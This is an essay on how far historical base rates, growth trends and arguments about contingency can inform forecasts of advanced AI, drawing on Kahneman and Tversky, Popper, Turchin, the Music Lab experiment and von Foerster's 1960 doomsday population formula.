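# Can patterns in history discipline forecasts of advanced AI?

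## How a pattern in history becomes a forecast

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do, often draw on history. Some economists extend curves of world growth that go back thousands of years. Others compare AI with electricity or the computer, and some social scientists look for the strains that came before past revolutions. They all rely on structural regularities, which are large-scale historical patterns that recur because the same process keeps producing them. Their critics point to contingency, the dependence of outcomes on particular events or choices that could easily have gone differently. They argue that a war, a discovery or a single leader can break a pattern just when a forecaster is relying on it.

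How much the past can help a forecast depends a good deal on the question. Three examples are what share of firms will use AI in five years, whether AI will bring political unrest, and whether AI will take control of the world's affairs away from people.

The question about firms has plenty of precedents. Businesses adopted electric motors, telephones and computers, and statisticians recorded how fast some of these spread. The US Census Bureau has also measured firms' AI use directly since September 2023, when 3.7% had used it in the previous two weeks, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Bureau's data, gives a figure of 24.6% for early October 2026, based on a broader survey question.

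Unrest also has a long record, but a messier one. A forecaster could count how often riots, strikes or revolutions followed a rapid change in work or incomes, but the count would depend heavily on what qualifies as unrest and which changes resemble AI. No machine has taken control of a society. The closest possible precedents are coups, conquests and the displacement of one species by another, and researchers dispute whether AI belongs in the same category as any of them.

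### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose 40 countries shifted rapidly from farm to factory work, and 6 of them had a revolution within twenty years. The 40 countries are the reference class, and the base rate is 15%.

The case for starting from base rates owes much to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report that became a well-known paper two years later, they considered someone who has to predict the sales of a new novel. That person knows details of the book, such as its author and plot, and may also know how novels of its kind usually sell. They argued that people rely on the details even when they have few of them, and give too little weight to the record of similar cases. They called forecasting from the details of the case the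 internal approach, and forecasting from the record of similar cases the external approach. These are now known as the inside view and the outside view.

Kahneman had seen the difference in a project of his own, which he describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% never finished and the rest took seven to ten years. He also rated their own team slightly below average. Until then he had not connected any of this with his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years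 later.

Eight years falls within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls the accuracy a fluke and does not count it as evidence. The general argument for the outside view is that a plan can go wrong in many ways, each of them unlikely. With ten independent hazards of 10% each, the chance of escaping all ten is only about 35%, and a planner who looks at the hazards one by one will tend to miss this. The record of similar projects already reflects the effects of such hazards, including those nobody could have named in advance.

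None of this means throwing the details away. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for combining the two views. Say an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast should move 0.6 of the way from the average to the editor's guess:

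4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

An editor who did no better than chance would have an index of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that they had not evaluated the procedure systematically, so later researchers had to test whether base rates make forecasters more accurate.

Choosing the reference class still requires judgment. The novel could belong with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. A narrower class offers closer matches but fewer of them. For some questions, such as when a cure for leukemia would be found, Kahneman and Tversky saw hardly any relevant record.

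For world growth, the outside view gives a less cautious forecast than the inside view, though it is often the more cautious of the two. An economist taking the inside view can reasonably expect the world economy to settle at 2.5% growth a year or less, given slowing population growth and the steady record of the richest countries. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, took the outside view and fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. The model projects that output will explode towards infinity, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman does not take the infinity literally, and wants to use the outside view to challenge the inside view without presuming that the outside view should win.

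### Why a good fit to old data is weak evidence

Roodman's model follows the historical estimates closely, as do many theories of long-run history. A close fit alone is weaker evidence for a forecast than it seems, because rules that fit the same data can give very different forecasts. Suppose a technology has 1,000 users in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 4,000 in its third. A rule that the number of users doubles every year fits these figures perfectly. So does a rule that the technology gains 1,000 users in the second year, 2,000 in the third, 3,000 in the fourth, and so on. For the fourth year the two rules give 8,000 and 7,000 users, a difference that might be too small to detect in real data. For the eleventh year they give 1,024,000 and 56,000.

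Roberts and Pashler's *How persuasive is a good fit?* argues that a reader who learns only that a theory with adjustable parts fits the data does not know what else it could have fitted, how firmly the data rule out the alternatives, or how likely other results were. If a theory could have fitted any plausible history, its fit to the actual one does not support it. This matters particularly for theories of history, because their makers can often adjust when a phase begins or which indicator represents it.

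Researchers can check a forecast with an out-of-sample test, which compares it with data that nobody used to build it. The cleanest way is to publish the forecast and wait. When a pattern takes fifty years to play out, researchers use a hindcast instead. They give the method only the data available at an earlier date, say 1970, and compare its output with what followed. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, prefers data from after the forecast to any substitute, and advises against choosing between time-series methods by how well they fit the data used to build them.

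A hindcast can make a method look better than it is, because the designer already knows roughly what happened after 1970 and may have quietly dropped several versions that failed. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* goes further and largely rejects the idea that simulated tests of this kind protect well against fitting a model too closely to old data. Passing a hindcast is therefore modest evidence for a method, though failing one still counts against it.

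A test also needs a benchmark to compare the forecast against. Armstrong suggests the base rate for a forecast about a single case, and "nothing will change" for a forecast about a series over time. The no-change forecast is harder to beat than it sounds. In one comparison Armstrong cites, covering 98 series of consumer-product sales over five years, it was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods.

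When forecasts take the form of probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form it is

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, gave an example with ten forecasts and rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's score was 0.095. Someone who gave the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.21. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so the original figures are twice as large.)

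Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is not enough by itself, since the constant 30% forecast in Brier's example is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which day to take an umbrella. Poor calibration is still a serious and common fault. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside those ranges 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did far better, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to repetition and quick feedback, neither of which is available to people forecasting whether AI will take control.

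Overall accuracy can also mislead when the event is rare, as Armstrong illustrates with the tornado forecasts that J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant, made in 1884. Finley was right on 917 of 934 occasions, or 98.2%, and predicted 11 of the 14 tornadoes. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right on 98.5% of occasions but missed all 14. The reported accuracy of a theory of revolutions can mislead in the same way if it comes mostly from predicting no revolution in calm years in stable countries.

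### Five conditions for a usable base rate

These points suggest a working test. A base rate from history deserves real weight in a forecast about AI if it meets five conditions.

1. There are enough independent cases. The European revolutions of 1848 broke out within months of one another and each encouraged the next, so a dataset that lists every country separately has more rows than independent cases. Small samples also leave wide margins. If an outcome has never occurred in 30 independent cases, its true rate could still be near 10%, since at that rate about 4% of such samples would contain no occurrence.

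2. The forecaster defined the class before knowing what answer it would give. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, shows how much room there is otherwise. The question is how likely any given century is to be the most important one for humanity. Counting the centuries of the human past, plus a future of about the same length, gives a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A future of billions of years lowers it to less than 1 in 10 million. If one assumes instead that people will launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilization at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that a given century is the decisive one returns to about 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic is fine each time. Someone free to choose among the counts afterwards could defend almost any starting point.

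3. People can measure the outcome. Even the share of firms using AI gives trouble here. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about any business function, and according to Tabarrok the figure jumped to about 18%. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, as Willison (2026) found when updating a chart of the results. Weighting matters as well: *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives 18% of firms, but 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and got 69%. And the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half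 of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, on data from the payments company Ramp, which do not come from a sample of all firms. A forecast for 2031 means little until it names the survey, the question and the weighting. "Unrest" needs at least as much care, and "control" might pass from people so gradually that observers would disagree about whether it had.

4. The pattern has succeeded on unseen data. Firms' own plans offer a small example. At the start of 2025 around 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched. More than 20% then expected to use it in the first half of 2026; the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for early May. That is a decent record for forecasts six months ahead. It is almost no evidence about forecasts five years ahead,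 and patterns that run over decades get far fewer tests.

5. AI leaves intact the process that generated the past cases. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that experts tend to assume normal conditions, and say that "all bets are off" if conditions change drastically. New technologies spread slowly through firms partly because managers had to work out what to do with them and retrain their staff. AI agents that did some of this work themselves could shorten the delay, though they might do little about customers' trust or legal liability. Strikes worked because employers needed workers, and coups failed when soldiers refused orders. If machines could replace the workers and the soldiers, the old frequencies might no longer apply. Of the five conditions this is the hardest to check, because the best evidence would come from after the change.

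### When the process may have changed

A forecaster who doubts the fifth condition does not have to choose between the base rate and nothing. Let q be the probability that the old process still holds. Then the probability of the outcome is

P = q × (historical rate) + (1 − q) × (rate if the process has changed)

Suppose serious unrest followed 5% of comparable shocks in the past, and the forecaster would expect it after 40% of them if AI has changed the process. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the process has not changed (q = 0.7), the probability of serious unrest after such a shock is P = 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%.

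The base rate disciplines this forecast by limiting what a forecaster can consistently believe. With the same two rates, anyone who puts the probability at 30% has to accept a q of about 0.29, which means believing that the old process has probably broken down, and should explain how. But the base rate does not determine the result, since 12 of the 15.5 percentage points come from the second half of the formula. Better historical research that cut the old rate from 5% to 3% would lower P by only 1.4 points, while a fall in q from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise P by 7 points, to 22.5%.

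*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies a formula of the same form to scientific assessments of catastrophic risk, replacing q with the chance that an argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The correction matters most when the original estimate is very low, as it is for anyone who argues that AI will not take control because nothing of the kind has happened before.

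Historical data are little help in estimating q. Ord and colleagues think accurate values are out of reach even in their own setting, though they find rough guides, such as an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. The guides for AI are poorer. If a pattern held through steam power, electrification and computing, that is some reason for a high q, but only for someone who already accepts that AI is one more technology of that sort, and the forecaster needed q because this is in doubt. There are also few past breaks to count. Roodman lists two marked accelerations of economic growth in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two events are too few to establish how likely a third is, let alone whether AI will cause it. The value of q, and the 40% that goes with it, have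 to come mostly from an inside view of what AI can do.

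## Arguments that history is too contingent to forecast

Some critics deny that historical rates deserve any weight in forecasts about the largest questions, even after adjusting for the chance that the old process no longer holds. The best known is the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief, which he called historicism, that history follows laws or patterns that social scientists can use to predict its later stages. He found this belief in many thinkers, above all in Marx, who held that capitalism must break down and give way to socialism.

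### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper condensed the argument into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through one at a time. The first three do most of the work:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
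3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

If that is right, there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics (step 4), and historicists are attempting something impossible (step 5).

The first premise is hard to dispute. McDonough's example is the discovery of antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. In support of the second premise, Popper argued that anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a logical proof and later published a more formal argument, meant to show that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

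McDonough uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate how the conclusion follows from the premises. Malthus expected the population to outgrow the food supply, causing mass starvation, but he could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. A forecast can also add to what people know. McDonough points out that employers could read Marx, learn where capitalism was weak and change their practices to prevent a revolution. A widely believed forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment could likewise lead governments to prevent it.

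The second premise is weaker than it looks. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made it true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people do not know yet, nobody knows it now, but it does not follow that there will be much of it or that it will change much. People can also foresee a discovery without knowing how to make it, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. A mathematician with no idea how to prove a conjecture can, without contradiction, give it a 60% chance of being proved within ten years, though the estimate may be poor.

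The conclusion also depends on new knowledge affecting the thing being forecast. The number of 30-year-olds in France in 2040 depends mostly on births in 2010 and on migration, and hardly at all on what scientists discover in the meantime. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book's preface, Popper wrote that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under given conditions.

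Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from prophecies, which are unconditional ("Y will happen"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought scientists could make long-term prophecies only about systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system nearly fits this description, but modern society does not. Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. A forecaster who extends a trend therefore needs to explain why those conditions will continue. Forecasting AI from past cases requires a similar condition, that AI leave intact the process that produced those cases.

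This argument applies more strongly to some AI forecasts than to others. The share of firms using AI next year depends mainly on products that already exist. The date when AI can do nearly all intellectual work may depend on methods nobody has found yet, and what happens afterwards depends on discoveries the AI systems themselves might make.

### Small causes, early accidents and rare extremes

History could be hard to forecast even if people stopped learning anything new. One possible reason is chaos, or sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In a chaotic system, small differences between two starting points grow until the two paths have little in common. Since nobody measures the starting point perfectly, the error in a forecast grows too, at first roughly as

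error after t years = starting error × 2^(t/d)

where d is the time errors take to double. If they double every year, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely buys only about ten more years of useful forecasts.

The killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 shows how much can depend on a detail. Officials had changed the route of his motorcade without telling the driver, who took a wrong turn and stopped the car close to Gavrilo Princip, the assassin who shot him. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Historians still argue about whether another crisis would soon have set off a similar war. If one would have, the wrong turn affected when and how war began much more than how likely it was.

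In path dependence, by contrast, an early accident favors one option, and each later choice reinforces it until switching becomes too expensive. A standard model starts with an urn that holds one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats. The share of red balls always settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so no one can forecast the final share at the start. After 1,000 draws, the next ball moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the final share is easy to forecast from the current one.

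The width of railway tracks has a similar history. George Stephenson used a gauge of about 4 feet 8 inches for early English railways because collieries in the north-east already used it for their wagons. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose just over 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, and his engines did better in official trials in 1845, but by then the narrower gauge had far more track. Parliament made the narrower gauge the standard for new passenger lines in Britain the following year, and the Great Western finished converting in 1892. More than half of the world's railways now use it. Nobody in 1825 could have predicted the narrower gauge's success from the merits of the two designs, but by 1850 it was fairly predictable, at least in Britain.

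In other cases a few extreme events make up most of the total. Suppose that disasters ten times as deadly are only a third as common. Each tenfold step up in size then adds more than three times as many deaths as the step below it, so the average depends mostly on the worst disaster so far and tends to rise as the record gets longer. The pandemic of 1889–90 killed about a million people. A forecaster in 1917 who took it as typical would have badly underestimated the influenza pandemic that began the next year. That pandemic killed tens of millions, more than all later influenza pandemics combined. War deaths follow a similar pattern. A long record without an extreme disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, which is a problem for anyone who uses past technologies to estimate the worst that AI could do.

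### Running the same market eight times

History happens only once, so it is usually impossible to tell whether an outcome was likely or a fluke. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by building a small market they could run several times. Their Music Lab website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

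The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of two groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The website randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. All eight worlds had the same kind of audience and the same songs, which all started at zero downloads. The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts.

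The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people who saw the download counts also saw the songs ranked by popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently, and ranking the songs increased the inequality. The winners also became harder to predict. Averaged over every pair of worlds, the difference in a song's share of downloads was larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group, and it was larger again when the songs were ranked. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

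No further information about the songs or the audience would have removed this variation, because the worlds did not differ in either. Someone who had seen seven of the worlds could still have predicted the overall pattern of high inequality in the eighth, but would have struggled to name its most popular song.

### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

The Music Lab teams could not tell whether better data might help forecasters in ordinary life, where people differ in many measurable ways. The Fragile Families Challenge addressed this more directly. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, invited researchers to use data from a study of American children born around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from the child's birth to age nine.

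The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams received the outcomes for half of the families and predicted the rest. In the end 160 teams made valid submissions, many of them using machine learning. The organizers scored them on outcomes that the teams had never seen, with the measure

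R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every family scores 0.

The best R² scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average for every family. At 0.05, it was less than 3% smaller. A simple model did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams had also seen how half of the families turned out at 15, an advantage that a real forecaster would lack.

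For a follow-up, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = variation among people with identical data + error in estimating the average for such people

A better algorithm can reduce only the second part. The interviews gave examples of the first part. One girl's father died after the last survey used for prediction, her mother became depressed, and the girl's grades fell sharply. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, but he reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. He did better after his mother made him come back upstairs.

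The researchers chose many of the children because their grades were far from the algorithm's predictions, so the interviews cannot show how common each kind of prediction error is. More variables might also capture some of what the surveys missed, but they make the averages harder to estimate unless the number of families grows as well. A survey taken at age nine also cannot record a death that happens later.

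### From songs and individuals to societies

The Music Lab result should apply best when people can see what others choose and the options are of similar quality. Copying might decide which of several similar AI assistants becomes dominant, or which of many small protests grows into a large one. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because people there also see advertising, read reviews and hear friends' opinions. But copying has limits when one option is clearly better. It could hardly have kept people using the telegraph instead of the telephone, though it could have affected which brand of telephone they bought.

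The Fragile Families result concerns individuals, and it does not follow that societies are equally unpredictable. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary widely. Accidents in separate lives partly cancel out. How far they cancel depends on whether people's outcomes move together. If every outcome has the same spread σ and every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the spread of the average across n people is

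σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the outcomes of 10,000 people are uncorrelated, their average varies only 1% as much as an individual outcome. With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of people, the average varies about 10% as much, and adding millions more people barely reduces that. Recessions, wars and new laws affect many people at once, so their effects do not cancel out in the average. If millions of people came to rely on the same few AI models for advice, their decisions might also become more correlated, and national averages might become less steady.

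Averaging also helps little when a few people make the important decisions. *Fireside Friday* (2021), a historian's blog post, objects to treating societies like a gas, whose behavior physicists can predict without following each molecule. The comparison works only if individuals are interchangeable. Replacing one voter with another usually has little effect on an election, but replacing a head of government during a crisis could change whether there is a war.

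### Turchin's reply

Peter Turchin has spent three decades analyzing data on states and empires, a field he calls cliodynamics. He defends the search for regularities in history and thinks critics exaggerate how unpredictable people are. In *Human Unpredictability is Overrated*, Turchin (2026) replies to Popper and to Michael Rose, who argued that any detailed theory of history eventually fails because of human creativity.

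Turchin begins with individuals, citing studies that used smartphone data to predict where people would be and what they would be doing, and Centaur, a computer model that predicts people's behavior in psychology experiments. Being unpredictable helps in a contest such as judo, but most daily life is more like dancing, where it helps to do what a partner expects. Turchin estimates that at least 90% of everyday interactions are of this second kind.

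This is a good answer to anyone who thinks free will makes all behavior random. It is less effective against critics of historical forecasting, because the decisions that matter most in history are seldom routine, and Turchin agrees that major life decisions are much harder to predict. One of his examples, driving on an agreed side of the road, even supports the critics. We can easily predict that drivers will keep left in Britain and right in France, but it would have been much harder to predict which side each country would choose before either custom existed.

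He then argues that groups are often more predictable than their members. Nobody can reliably predict who will die by suicide tomorrow, but the number of suicides in the United States in a year is predictable within a small margin of error. This is largely true, though the margin is wider than the size of the population would suggest. If about 50,000 deaths a year were independent, chance would typically move the total by around 220, or less than half a percent. Official figures rose by nearly 5%, from about 46,000 in 2020 to about 48,200 in 2021, so something was affecting many people at once.

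#### Does simultaneous discovery make discoveries predictable?

Turchin disputes Popper's second premise by pointing out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity in 1865, but other scientists ignored them. In 1900 three researchers rediscovered them and published within two months of one another. Calculus and evolution by natural selection also had more than one discoverer. Turchin concludes that a discovery depends on a society that is ready for it as well as on a brilliant individual.

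People have long collected evidence for this. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently at around the same time. Merton (1963) observed that people in many professions had been noticing such cases for a century and a half. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiple discoveries, though two papers can replace the same older paper without containing the same idea. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* concludes only that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that researchers know will be important and less common for the rest.

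Multiple discovery makes history less dependent on particular people. Suppose five teams are working separately on a problem, each with a constant chance of success, and each would take ten years on average to solve it alone. The expected wait for the first success is 10/5 = 2 years. If one team gives up, the expected wait rises to 10/4 = 2.5 years. When several companies are pursuing similar advances in AI, the failure of one may cause only a short delay.

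The date is another matter. It helps to split the date of a discovery into two parts:

date of discovery = date when the necessary knowledge and tools exist + delay until someone uses them

Near-simultaneous discoveries suggest that a discovery can come soon after the necessary knowledge and tools exist. But a forecaster cannot use them to predict when that knowledge and those tools will exist, which usually depends on earlier discoveries that are just as hard to date. A biologist in 1870 who was sure that someone would rediscover Mendel's rules would still have had no good reason to predict 1900 rather than 1880 or 1930. Ogburn and Thomas themselves thought that inventions were inevitable once the preconditions existed, but unknowable in advance.

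Even the short gaps are partly a selection effect. Once a discovery becomes well known, nobody can make it independently, so a rival who would have needed another 20 years never appears on the list. The recorded gaps are therefore short even if the rivals would have finished far apart. Mendel's 35-year gap is visible only because so few people had noticed his paper.

#### Steady trends and chaos

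Turchin's other example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which continued for decades. It is a problem for a strong reading of Popper, because the doubling depended on a long series of inventions, and forecasters could predict the overall result without predicting the inventions. Popper would have replied that it was a trend, which could end when conditions changed. Moore's law is also famous partly because it lasted, so it does not show how often a trend that looks equally steady after ten years continues for another thirty.

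Turchin agrees that nobody can predict the dynamics of societies very accurately far into the future, but he attributes this to chaos, or sensitive dependence on initial conditions, rather than to human creativity. The cause matters little to anyone trying to predict the politics of 2060 in detail, but chaos still allows some long-range forecasts. January 2040 in Chicago will almost certainly be colder than the following July, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on 15 January.

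Turchin also says that prediction is overrated. He has long distinguished predictions that test a theory from prophecies about what will happen, much as Popper did. *Fireside Friday* finds this hard to reconcile with his confident statements to journalists about coming trouble. In 2010 he also publicly forecast unrest in the United States, and that forecast can be checked against what happened.

### Where the two sides can agree

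Popper allowed some conditional and economic predictions, and Turchin accepts that detailed long-range prediction is impossible. Both can therefore agree that predictability depends on what the forecaster is predicting, whether it is one case or an average over many, and how far ahead it is. None of these factors gives a simple rule. Averages are usually steadier than individual cases, but not when one shock affects every case or a single disaster accounts for most of the total. Nearer events are usually easier to predict, but after 1,000 draws from the urn, the long-run share is almost settled while the next draw is still uncertain.

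History can therefore support one forecast about a subject but not another. The forecast that a few companies will have most of the AI market in 2036 relies on a pattern like the unequal song popularity that appeared in all eight Music Lab worlds. Forecasting which companies they will be is more like picking the most popular song before anyone has downloaded it.

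## Accelerating growth of the world economy

Some forecasts of advanced AI start from a pattern that spans human history. The world's population and output have grown for thousands of years, and their percentage growth rates have tended to rise too. The earliest doublings of world output probably took millennia. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts the most recent doubling at 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger. In exponential growth the percentage rate stays the same, as in a savings account that pays 3% whatever the balance.

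If the historical pattern of accelerating growth continued, the world economy would soon be growing faster than anyone alive has seen, and many people who expect this think AI would cause it. The best-known forecast based on this kind of pattern was about population, and the date it gave passed in November 2026.

### People, ideas and more people

The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop, which Michael Kremer set out in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people come up with more ideas. A population twice as large produces about twice as many, and everyone can use them, since any number of farmers can copy a better plough. Better technology produces more food, and when most families live close to subsistence, more food means that more children survive. The population grows until the average person is about as poor as before, and the larger population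 then comes up with ideas even faster.

Kremer's simplest model assumes that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, and that the population is always as large as the technology can feed. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.1% a year, a population of 200 million will grow by 0.2%.

Kremer also checked the idea without relying on estimates of the ancient world's population. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, off the Tasmanian coast. If more people means faster progress, regions that started with more people should have pulled ahead over thousands of years of separation. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the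 people of Flinders Island had died out. The theory predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let y be the size of the population or the economy. The standard equation for superexponential growth is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The number B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is 0 the rate never changes, and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the rate rises with size. Kremer's simplest model has B = 1.

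Any B above 0 takes y to infinity at a finite date. The easiest way to see this is to follow y^(−B), which gets smaller as y gets larger. By the chain rule it changes at the rate

−B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt = −sB

which is constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line and must reach zero on some date, t_c, and it can only be zero if y is infinite. Before then,

y^(−B) = sB(t_c − t)

Substituting this into the growth rate s·y^B gives

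growth rate = 1 / (B(t_c − t))

The growth rate therefore depends only on B and the time left. With B = 1 and 200 years to go, the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 200 years. No real economy can do this, so the equation has to fail at some point before t_c, but it can't be used to predict when, or what will happen instead.

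### The doomsday forecast

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a forecast of this kind in *Science*. They gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve to them. In billions of people, the result was

population = 179 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This makes B almost exactly 1, as in Kremer's simplest model. The population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

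The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's website lists follow-ups, including articles in *Science* from 1975 and 1987, the second titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. By October 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

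Retrospectives give different dates for the formula's failure. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the end of the close fit in the late 1970s. The growth rate fell below the formula's before the total did. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, when the formula implied only 1.7%. By 1980 the formula implied 2.1%, and actual growth had slowed to about 1.8%. Population had grown so fast in the 1960s that the total stayed above the formula's curve until the mid-1990s.

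Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the world's birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. Kremer's loop no longer held, because it required more output to lead to more surviving children, and families instead became smaller as countries grew richer and women gained education and contraception.

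#### Did anyone believe it?

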